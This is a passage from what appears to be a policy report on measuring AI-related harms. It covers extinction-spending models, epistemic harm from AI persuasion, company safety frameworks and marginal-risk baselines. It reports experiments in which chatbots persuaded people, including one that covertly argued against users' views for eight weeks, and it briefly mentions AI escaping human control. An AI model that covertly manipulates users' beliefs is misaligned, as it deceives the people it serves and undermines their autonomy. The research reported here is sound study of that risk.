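- Future generations count for nothing.

With these assumptions, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Giving weight to one future generation as large as today's population raises the best amount to 29.5%. In 10 million simulations with varied assumptions but no weight on future generations, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP. It is zero in about a third of the simulations, usually because the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones recommended spending at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

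The baseline result in the March 2025 version of the paper doesn't fit its own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person but lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units, since the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods. If both are in years, the first dollar of spending brings about 40 cents of benefit, and the best amount to spend is zero. The simulations seem to have the same problem.

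Raising the risk to 5%, the lower of the survey's two medians, restores much of Jones's conclusion. With his other assumptions unchanged, the corrected calculation then supports spending about 8% of GDP a year. The break-even risk is around 2.4%. These figures depend just as heavily on how much a dollar of spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

Jones has also modelled whether faster growth could justify the risk of extinction. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises that earlier model, in which explosive growth is worth the risk only if extra consumption remains very valuable as people get richer (η close to 1), or if AI greatly lengthens lives.

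### Permanent harm without extinction

Humanity could also survive but lose most of its future. Bostrom's *existential risks* include a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a world that develops advanced technology but permanently misuses it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes catastrophic from existential risks by whether humanity can recover. It lists authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people through AI surveillance as a catastrophic risk, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove as an existential one. People might suffer equally under both in any given year, but only the second would be permanent.

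It is hard to know in advance whether a regime will be permanent. Past dictatorships have fallen to wars, coups and uprisings, and Bostrom points out that something is more likely to break a stable pattern over a longer period. AI might remove some of these threats to a regime, for instance by letting rulers depend less on soldiers who could refuse orders, but calling a regime "irreversible" hides the uncertainty about whether it will last.

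Bostrom's scale for the scope of a risk measures persistence roughly, with one level for harms that affect many generations and another for harms that affect nearly all future generations. A more precise method is to estimate the chance of recovery each year. If that chance stays constant, the average duration of the harm in years is 1 divided by the chance, so a harm with a 2% yearly chance of recovery lasts 50 years on average.

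In the Epistemic case, a campaign has a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanently ending competitive elections in a country of 340 million people. The table relaxes the assumption that the loss is permanent and assumes, for illustration, that a year without competitive elections is as bad for each person as losing a tenth of a year of life.

| Yearly chance that elections return | Average duration | Expected loss in life-years |
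|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 340,000 |
| 2% | 50 years | 1.7 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 34 million |
| 0% | Forever | No limit |

The Bio outbreak causes a loss of about 1.6 million life-years if its victims would otherwise have lived another 40.7 years on average. This makes it more severe than the Epistemic case if elections usually return within a decade, about as severe if they take 50 years, and much less severe if they take 1,000. If elections never return, the expected loss in the Epistemic case is finite only if later years count for less or the country eventually ceases to exist.

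## Epistemic harms, which have no natural unit

The life-year figures for the Epistemic case depend on an invented exchange rate between elections and years of life. Cyber and biological harms can be given a first estimate without such an assumption, because a company can add up its lost output and a health ministry can count deaths. When a chatbot misleads someone, there is no repair bill to measure the harm, and the person usually doesn't know they were misled.

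Researchers could measure epistemic harm by the number of people exposed, shifts in opinion, the accuracy of beliefs, trust, experts' ratings of democracy, or what people would pay to avoid the harm. A good unit would track something that matters, and amounts from different people and events would add up to a meaningful total.

### People exposed

Platforms can count how many people see a message, and they can add these counts together if they don't count anyone twice. Raman and colleagues' sketch of a misinformation threshold relies partly on this kind of count. But a false cancer cure that reaches 10,000 patients can do far more damage than a false rumour about a footballer that reaches 10 million fans. The count also includes people who ignored the message or already believed it.

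### Shifts in opinion

Persuasion experiments measure a message's effect by comparing people who received it with similar people who didn't. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI model or a person who tried to persuade them. A control group talked to an AI about something non-political. The table shows how much further opinions moved towards the persuader's side than in the control group.

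| Persuader | Average shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the policies themselves. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. The AI's advantage seems to come from volume, since its replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

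In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by 21p.

People in these experiments had agreed to a long conversation with someone who wanted to change their mind. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied something closer to ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot and let registered voters from three US states use it for four weeks, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the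 end one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. To make these figures easier to interpret, Velez and colleagues treated one survey question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot proposal, counting supporters as yes votes and everyone else as no votes. By this measure, the covert campaign shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted it by 21. The 95% confidence interval for the covert campaign runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, which is consistent with no effect.

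A message has to reach people and then convince them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had already used this distinction to compare the cost of persuading voters by chatbot and by ordinary campaigning. The covert chatbot did poorly at both steps. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The third of users with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but the effect on them was no larger, so counting exposures would have suggested more than twice as much harm in the top third as in the bottom third.

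The 13 points in the first study and the 21 points in the second are in different units. The 13 is how far people moved along a scale of agreement, and the 21 is the share of people who switched from no to yes. Velez and colleagues also report that the open conversation moved opinion by 0.49 on a five-point scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, that is about 12 points, so the two studies found almost the same effect. The covert campaign's 0.05 becomes about 1 point. The open conversation was about ten times as persuasive as the covert campaign when measured on the scale of agreement, and 21 times as persuasive when measured by hypothetical votes.

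Multiplying the average shift by the number of people reached gives a total, and ranking harms by total can give a different order from ranking them by average shift. Suppose 100 million voters use a chatbot. If it argues covertly with all of them and changes 1% of their votes, that is a million votes. If it argues openly and only 2% of users agree to talk, a 21-point shift among those 2 million people changes 420,000 votes. The open approach changes more votes only if about 5% or more agree to talk.

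### From a shift to a harm

Neither experiment shows how much harm persuasion does. Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued for basic income with people who opposed it and against it with people who supported it. If one group was right about the policy, the chatbot pushed that group away from the better view and the other group towards it, but the 21-point figure includes both shifts equally.

Some large shifts are clearly improvements. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, more than the open conversation in their own study did. Most people would also be glad that the AI raised more money for Save the Children. But persuasion doesn't automatically favour the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changing people's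 minds. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

Opinions can also drift back. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months later. In that group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The harm from a misleading conversation therefore depends heavily on whether people act on it the next day or the next year. Talking to a chatbot every day might renew the effect, although Velez and colleagues found no clear sign in their weekly surveys that covert persuasion builds up.

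Finally, a new opinion may not change any decision. In a referendum, misleading 1% of voters into switching from no to yes would reverse the result if yes was losing by 49.5% to 50.5%, but not if it was losing by 40% to 60%, even though the voters are equally misled in both cases.

Analysts can sometimes follow the steps all the way to a familiar unit. Suppose a chatbot tells 10 million people that a useless supplement protects them from a disease:

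- 1% believe it, which is 100,000 people.
- 15% of those still believe it when a doctor offers them a vaccine, which leaves 15,000.
- A third of those refuse the vaccine, which leaves 5,000.
- 1 in 500 of those die of the disease but would have lived if vaccinated, which makes 10 deaths.

Every step in this invented chain is uncertain, and an error in any of them carries through to the result. Still, the chain lets analysts count the harm alongside other deaths, as long as they don't also count the same deaths under epidemics. Such a chain doesn't capture damage to people's ability to govern themselves, which may cause no deaths or financial losses.

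### Accuracy of belief

Scoring beliefs for accuracy distinguishes deception from education. A common score is the squared difference between the probability someone gives a claim and its truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a driver thinks a bridge is 60% likely to be safe, and a chatbot raises this to 90%. An opinion survey would record a 30-point shift whether or not the bridge is safe. The driver's error, however, falls from (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 to 0.01 if the bridge is safe and rises from 0.36 to 0.81 if it is unsafe.

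The score works only for questions with a known answer, and no test can establish whether, for example, a government ought to pay a basic income. Changes in confidence are hard to judge for the same reason. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments in which conversations with AI about housing, immigration and economic policy left people less sure of their views for up to 21 days. That would benefit people who had been overconfident but harm those who had good reasons for their views.

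Errors don't add up easily either. A thousand people who are wrong about a film star's age have a larger total error than one driver who is wrong about the bridge. To get a sensible total, an analyst has to weight each belief by what depends on it, and the total is then determined mostly by those weights.

### Trust and ratings of democracy

A survey question repeated every year makes it easy to see a decline in trust in the news, courts or elections. But trust is valuable only when it is deserved. If a state broadcaster lies and an exposé cuts the share of people who trust it from 70% to 40%, an analyst who adds up losses of trust would count the exposé as a harm, even though people now understand their situation better.

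People can also keep trusting a chatbot while it manipulates them. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, people whose chatbot was covertly arguing with them trusted it about as much as the control group did. They were slightly more likely to say that it seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, so asking about bias would have detected the manipulation better than asking about trust.

Some researchers ask experts to rate each country's elections, courts and press, and combine the ratings into an index, for instance from 0 to 1. The index measures something closer to what people fear losing than a shift in opinion about one policy. Opinions can shift without a matching change in the health of a democracy. Argyle et al. (2025) found that persuasive AI changed people's attitudes and their support for candidates, but had weaker and inconsistent effects on how fairly they were willing to treat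 political opponents.

An index reacts slowly and is little help in identifying causes. If a country's score drops from 0.80 to 0.75 in a year with a recession, a new government and a wave of AI-written propaganda, an analyst can't tell from the score how much the propaganda contributed. Scores are also hard to add across countries. A drop of 0.05 may mean something different in a secure democracy than in a country about to lose its last independent court, and the analyst has to decide whether a country of 300 million people counts for more than one of 1 million.

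### What people would pay

Measuring epistemic harm in money would make it comparable with other harms. Researchers could ask people what they would pay to remove a threat, as they do for small risks of death, and add up the answers. In the Epistemic case, 340 million people face a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanently losing competitive elections. The table shows the average amount each person would have to be willing to pay to remove that threat for it to match the other cases.

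| Matches | Total | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| Bio, without its deaths | $20 billion | $59 |
| Cyber, without its deaths | $60 billion | $176 |
| Bio, with each death valued at $14.1 million | $584 billion | $1,718 |

These break-even figures are useful because they don't require a survey. A reader who would pay $200 but not $1,000 ranks the Epistemic case above the Cyber case's financial loss and below the Bio case once the Bio deaths are given a dollar value.

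The survey would be less reliable. People rarely buy protection for elections, so their answers would be guesses, and they may name about the same amount whether the chance of losing elections is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. If they answer $176, the implied loss is $176,000 per person in the first case and $1.76 million in the second. People already fooled by a campaign might pay nothing to stop it. Rich people would also have more influence on the total, which seems especially wrong when the harm is to a system that gives everyone one vote.

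### How companies and the EU treat manipulation

OpenAI tracked persuasion in an early version of its safety framework, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and graded each from low to critical. The company removed persuasion in April 2025. Its revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits tracking to capabilities whose risks are plausible, measurable, severe, not possible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

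OpenAI explained the removal by saying that persuasion risks didn't fit these criteria and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It said it would address them through its rules against political manipulation, campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse of its products.

OpenAI didn't say which criteria persuasion fails, but its definition of severe harm mentions only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. With no deaths or costs recorded, the Epistemic case would not meet that definition, however bad it is to lose elections permanently. Persuasion also may not meet the requirement that tests "closely track the potential for the severe harm". In Velez and colleagues' study, the usual kind of persuasion experiment showed an effect ten times as large as that of covert persuasion in everyday use.

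Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced a new critical level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and severe additional harm could reasonably result. The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) uses a world without generative AI as the baseline for that harm and labels the level exploratory. It gives no figure for "substantially" or "severe". The levels for weapons and cyberattacks have no figures either, but assessors can at least measure those harms in deaths or dollars.

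Researchers have started to develop tests for manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which expands on earlier tests of Google's Gemini 3 Pro model, describes experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. The experiments measure changes in what people believe and do, and separately measure whether the model behaves manipulatively. Measuring the behaviour can reveal manipulation that a test of accuracy would miss, such as a chatbot frightening someone into a true belief.

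According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers of the most capable models that sign the EU's Code of Practice must always assess harmful manipulation, along with cyber offence, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. They have to estimate how likely and how severe each risk is and decide whether it is acceptable. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) treats model testing as integral to this work.

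OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with the Code, now lists manipulation again. But it estimates severity and probability only for the other three risks, and defines tiers of increasing danger only for those three, so manipulation is not yet ranked against them. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

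### Should a harm without a measure have a threshold?

Some critics think companies neglect these harms because they are hard to count. Fortune (2025) reported that several critics objected when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, and the commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* called this the one big change its author was "definitely not okay with". A severity threshold stated in deaths and dollars ranks manipulation last regardless of the evidence, because the harm it does is hard to measure in either unit.

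The opposing view is that nobody can apply a threshold without a measure. Suppose two assessors learn that a new model shifts opinions by 13 points in a 14-minute conversation. One calls this substantial and wants to delay the release, while the other replies that most of the effect will be gone within a year and that few users will ever have such a conversation. The word "substantially" doesn't settle the dispute, and a company under pressure to release its model will probably prefer the second reading. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) criticised the EU's definition as too abstract for similar reasons and wanted it to name concrete threats, such as fake messages that discourage people from voting. Naming such threats would also help with measurement, because researchers could try to count the votes that people didn't cast.

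The second view is right about thresholds but doesn't justify ignoring the harm. Courts convict people of reckless driving without a number that defines recklessness, and a company can forbid covert political persuasion without knowing how bad it is. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could check whether a company follows such a rule, since covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers. But without a measure of severity, a company can't decide how much to spend on preventing manipulation rather than pathogens or cyberattacks. If it divides its budget using only the severity numbers it has, it in effect treats the severity of manipulation as zero.

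## Compared with what: baselines for AI's contribution

Criminals stole money and propagandists lied to voters long before chatbots existed. A company deciding whether to release a model therefore needs to know how much harm the model would add, which depends on how much harm the company assumes would happen without it.

*Absolute risk* is the total risk from a source. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds relative to a stated baseline:

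marginal risk = risk with the model − risk under the baseline

In the invented example below, the chance of a major biological attack in the next year is 3% if a developer releases its new model.

| What attackers could use without the new model | Chance of an attack | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Internet search but no AI | 1.0% | 2.0 percentage points |
| The best AI models of 2023 | 1.2% | 1.8 points |
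| The developer's previous model | 2.4% | 0.6 points |
| Competitors' current models | 2.8% | 0.2 points |

The absolute risk is 3% throughout, but the marginal risk is ten times as large in the first row as in the last. A "no AI" baseline normally allows internet search, since hardly anyone works without it. This baseline is getting harder to test, because many search engines now answer questions with AI.

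*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, sorts baselines into two types. A *pre-AI baseline* is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI baseline* includes the most dangerous models already available.

Using a fixed year as a baseline can also mean comparing the present with the world as it was that year, or with the present world if it had only that year's AI. Suppose cyberattacks cost a country $100 billion in 2023 and $150 billion in 2026. If attackers in 2026 had only had the AI models of 2023, the cost would still have reached $130 billion, because more businesses had moved online. Newer AI then accounts for $20 billion of the $50 billion rise. The second comparison is more useful because it separates the effect of newer AI from other changes. Anthropic's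 *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses it for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and a footnote gives the example of "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023".

### Why developers look at marginal risk

Marginal risk is the change in risk that results from a decision. If the chance of an attack is 2.8% without a new model and 3% with it, cancelling the release lowers the chance by 0.2 percentage points. A company that treated the whole 3% as the effect of its release might hold back a useful model for a very small reduction in risk.

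Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend using marginal risk for most harms that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks. They also mention the legal test of whether the harm would have occurred but for the model. For harms that only AI can cause, such as an AI system escaping human control, the risk without AI is zero, so the absolute risk equals the marginal risk against a no-AI baseline.

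Marginal risk is also easier to measure. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that catastrophes are too rare for anyone to calculate a reliable frequency. But a researcher can give one group of volunteers an AI model and another a search engine, and see which group gets further with a difficult laboratory task.

An AI system can be compared with the process it would replace even when nobody knows the right answer. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose this comparison in *MARIA* because the true outcomes are often delayed, expensive to find out or unknowable. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies the idea to judging bids for contracts. In 200 synthetic cases, an AI paired with a human gave inconsistent decisions 0.2% less often than two humans did. This supports saying that the new process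 is no worse, but hardly that it is slightly better, since 0.2% of 200 cases is less than half a case. Consistency also doesn't show that the decisions are right, because two judges can agree and both be wrong.

Experiments like these don't measure marginal risk directly. If a model doubles an attacker's chance of success, it adds 1 percentage point when that chance was 1%, but only 0.001 percentage points when it was 0.001%. The developer still has to estimate how likely the harm was to begin with.

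### What the developers' frameworks say

The large AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which capabilities they consider dangerous and how they will respond. A company may use one baseline to judge whether a model is dangerous and another to decide how strong its safeguards must be.

OpenAI uses two pre-AI baselines. To judge whether a model helps novices make known biological or chemical weapons, OpenAI compares it with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". Its lowest tier covers models that offer little advantage over "publicly available information or search engines". For cyberattacks, the middle tier covers models that remove "existing bottlenecks" but doesn't specify a year, so the comparison may shift as attackers' tools improve.

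OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, in a "Marginal risk" section quoted by Williams and colleagues, allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. The reduction must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and OpenAI must announce it and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

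Anthropic has changed its position more openly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment to safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels", which is an absolute standard. The current policy no longer promises to meet this standard regardless of what other developers do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It describes the old commitment as independent of what other developers did. That description is slightly too simple, because version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

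The new policy still requires Anthropic to report the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and to acknowledge when it is significant. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems", it must also explain:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how much this comparison affected its assessment
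- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

Anthropic also makes some promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, when a delay would hurt Anthropic most. For cases the promises don't cover, Anthropic says in its policy only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

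Williams and colleagues found that four other companies also referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models. The wording below is from October 2025.

| Company | Words in its framework | What the words imply |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | "meaningfully different from other publicly available models" | Security can be weaker if similar public models have weaker security |
| Meta | "would not occur without this particular model" | A model is critical only if nothing else would do |
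| Microsoft | "currently available open-weights models" | These models are part of the baseline |
| Amazon | "publicly available research or existing tools" | Competitors' models may be part of the baseline |

If two companies release equally dangerous models, a literal reading of Meta's test oddly implies that neither is critical, because an attack that needs at least one of them would still occur without the other. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

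Some companies compare prices instead. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) includes a table with a Meta threshold for attacks that cost significantly less than similar services on the black market. The developer Magic has a threshold for models that make it at least ten times cheaper for an expert to find unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure. Prices are easier to check than probabilities, but they change. If earlier models have already made criminal services cheap, a new model has to make attacks cheaper still to cross Meta's threshold.

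### Small steps that add up

Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, and each new AI release multiplies that chance by 1.1. After *n* releases, the yearly chance is 1% × 1.1ⁿ.

| Releases | Yearly risk | Rise over the previous release | Rise over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.21% | 10% | 21% |
| 5 | 1.61% | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 2.59% | 10% | 159% |

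After ten releases the risk is 2.6 times what it was at the start, although each developer can truthfully say that its model raised the existing risk by only a tenth. Five developers that each released two models a year would reach that level in a year.

If the developers allow any release that adds less than 15% to the current risk, all ten models pass. If they instead cap the total at 50% above its starting point, the fifth model fails. A limit in percentage points, such as 0.1 points per release, slows the drift but doesn't stop it, because ten releases can still double the risk to 2%.

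The ICML paper found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they used. It argues that with post-AI baselines, each model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptably high. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this gradual increase "risk creep" in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

Real releases won't all add the same percentage. Some may lower the risk, because defenders can use a model to find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them. But a company that always uses the current level of risk as its baseline can't tell from its own assessments whether the total risk is rising or falling.

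The Frontier Model Forum also sees problems with a fixed baseline, which could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry on, and which ignores changes in the world unrelated to AI. The second problem mostly goes away if the developer uses today's world with old AI models as the baseline rather than an earlier year. The first is a reason not to stop every release at a fixed line, but a company can report the rise since 2023 without promising to stop at any particular level. It would then have one number for the effect of this release and another for the rise since 2023, and the second would take little extra work once it had tested its model against the older tools.

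### When somebody else would do it anyway

Companies that use competitors' models as the baseline can argue that withholding what others already offer prevents no harm. If a terrorist can get the same help elsewhere, one company's safeguards make its product worse without making anyone safer.

This is sometimes true, but Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold in cases of misuse. People who want to do harm must know about the less careful competitor, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Suppose 1,000 people a year ask a well-guarded model for help with a crime, and it refuses. If 900 of them go to a competitor and 100 give up, the safeguards are only a tenth as useful as they would be without the competitor, but they still stop 100 people.

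The argument is weaker for accidents, whose number depends on how many people use a model. Suppose a competitor's chatbot has 100 million users and gives seriously harmful health advice to 1 in a million of them each year, or 100 people. A company with 400 million users has safeguards that prevent such advice. If it relaxes them to the competitor's standard, another 400 people get harmful advice each year, and the total rises from 100 to 500 even though the competitor's chatbot was already available.

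The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* makes a similar point with an example from biology. It imagines a laboratory whose poor security creates a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. Learning that other laboratories were just as careless would not reduce this laboratory's own 1% risk. Williams and colleagues apply this reasoning to losing control of AI. If one risky model carries a 1% chance of such an event, a second one could double the total risk.

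Adding a developer matters much less when the total is already very high. A reader's comment on the *Marginal risk is BS* post gives an example in which a third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points to a total risk of 89.28%. Those numbers follow if each developer has an independent 80% chance of building a dangerous system, and catastrophe has a 90% chance of following if at least one of them does:

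| Developers | Calculation | Total risk | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 0.9 × (1 − 0.2²) | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 0.9 × (1 − 0.2³) | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

Each of the three developers can treat the other two as the baseline and say that it adds only 2.88 points. These contributions total 8.64 points, so more than 80 points of risk don't appear in anyone's assessment. Each developer's own contribution also looks smaller as the others behave worse.

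Courts have faced the same problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that he would have fallen ill without exposure at its mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every operator liable. Williams and colleagues also doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures by arguing that a competitor had caused more deaths.

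Another commenter objected that developers don't rely on this argument, because they believe their own involvement improves the odds of a good future. Some probably believe that, and Anthropic makes a version of that case in its policy. But this is a claim about benefits, and it needs separate evidence, because showing that a model adds little risk doesn't show that it does any good.

Companies may also be wrong about their competitors. Before lowering its safeguards, a company has to establish that a competitor's model is as capable as its own, that the competitor's protections are weaker, and that matching them won't noticeably raise the total risk. Developers find it hard to judge capabilities even in their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it applied stronger protections because it couldn't yet tell whether the model needed them. A company knows less about a competitor's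 safeguards, some of which are secret, and commercial pressure gives it a reason to underestimate them.

The reasoning can become circular if companies' baselines include models that competitors haven't released yet. Company A might relax its safeguards because it expects Company B to release a risky model, while B does the same because it expects A to, and both companies then release risky models. Koessler and colleagues raise this worry and say developers need to define clearly which competitors' systems the baseline includes.

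A baseline that includes a competitor's model may later need to be lowered, because a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers or fix its safeguards. Developers that relaxed their own safeguards in response to that model should then restore them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that releasing an *open-weight* model, whose parameters anyone can download, can't be undone, and that users can strip out its safeguards. A dangerous open-weight model is therefore the strongest case for the "anyway" argument. But the paper also notes that running and modifying the largest of these models takes a lot of computing power and skill. A well-funded group may be able to do that, but an amateur can't and may still depend on a company's chatbot.

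### Ratios and differences

Developers can state a rise in risk as a ratio ("twice as likely") or as a difference ("1 percentage point more"). Koessler and colleagues recommend the difference, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In a country with 100,000 heart attack deaths and 10 shark attack deaths a year, the first rise means 5,000 more deaths a year and the second means one more every two years.

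*Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports experts' estimates of the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell back to 0.4% when they also assumed safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These are judgements about an event with very few precedents, so the experts could all be wrong in the same direction.

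Now suppose that fraud costs its victims $500 billion a year and AI raises this by 10%. The fraud figures are invented.

| | Without the AI capability | With it | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 0.3% a year | 1.5% a year | 5 | 1.2 percentage points |
| Fraud | $500 billion a year | $550 billion a year | 1.1 | $50 billion |

By ratio, the epidemic is the bigger concern. Comparing the differences requires a common unit. The smallest epidemic that counts kills 100,000 people, a loss of $1.41 trillion at $14.1 million per death. An extra 1.2% chance of that is an expected loss of about $17 billion a year, and the added loss from fraud is three times as large. If the average epidemic of this kind kills a million people, the expected loss is about $170 billion, which makes the epidemic the bigger concern again. The two losses are equal at an average of roughly 300,000 deaths.

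The ratio leaves out severity, so it would still be 5 whether the epidemic killed everyone or gave 100,000 people a mild cold. The difference includes severity once the analyst multiplies it by the size of the harm, but any error in that size then affects the result. Fraud might also rank lower if the analyst treated the stolen money as a transfer, like a ransom, and counted only the real resources that fraud wastes.

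Differences are harder to estimate than ratios because they need a baseline in dollars, deaths or probability. If AI raises the cost of cybercrime by 10%, the ratio is 1.1 whatever the cost was before. But published estimates of that cost differ about a thousandfold, so the difference could be a few billion dollars or a few trillion. An analyst who trusts an experiment but not the baseline may prefer to report the ratio. Ratios can also give early warning, since a rare risk that has just grown fivefold may keep growing. But a developer shouldn't use them to decide which of two harms is worse.

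### One baseline for every kind of harm

Even when we measure differences from the baseline in the same unit, the choice of baseline can change how the harms rank. The figures below are invented and show expected losses in billions of dollars a year.

| | Without modern AI | With the models already available | After a new release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 100 | 180 | 190 |
| Engineered disease | 10 | 20 | 40 |

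In this example, AI has added $90 billion to losses from cyberattacks and $30 billion to losses from disease against the pre-AI baseline, so cyberattacks rank as the more severe harm. Disease ranks higher against the post-AI baseline, because the new release adds $20 billion to disease losses and $10 billion to cyberattack losses. The ranking changes because earlier models already gave hackers most of the help AI could offer, while the new one gives real help to people working with pathogens.

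Both rankings are correct, because they compare different quantities. The developer of the new model can still prevent the $10 billion and the $20 billion, so it should concentrate on safeguards against biological misuse. A legislature that wants to know which harm AI has increased most should compare the $90 billion with the $30 billion.

An analyst who mixes the baselines answers neither question. If they measure disease against the world without AI and cyberattacks against the current one, disease adds $30 billion and cyberattacks $10 billion, so disease looks three times as important. Readers could make this mistake with OpenAI's tiers, which measure biological help against the tools of 2021 and cyberattack help against current bottlenecks. The tiers describe capabilities, and OpenAI doesn't add them up, but anyone who used them to rank the two risks would first have to choose a single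 baseline.

A government deciding what to spend on defence has less reason to separate out AI's share, because vaccines and software updates protect people regardless of where the attacker got help. It should start from the full $190 billion and $40 billion and compare how much of each it could prevent for the same money.

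## Severity thresholds in company frameworks and laws

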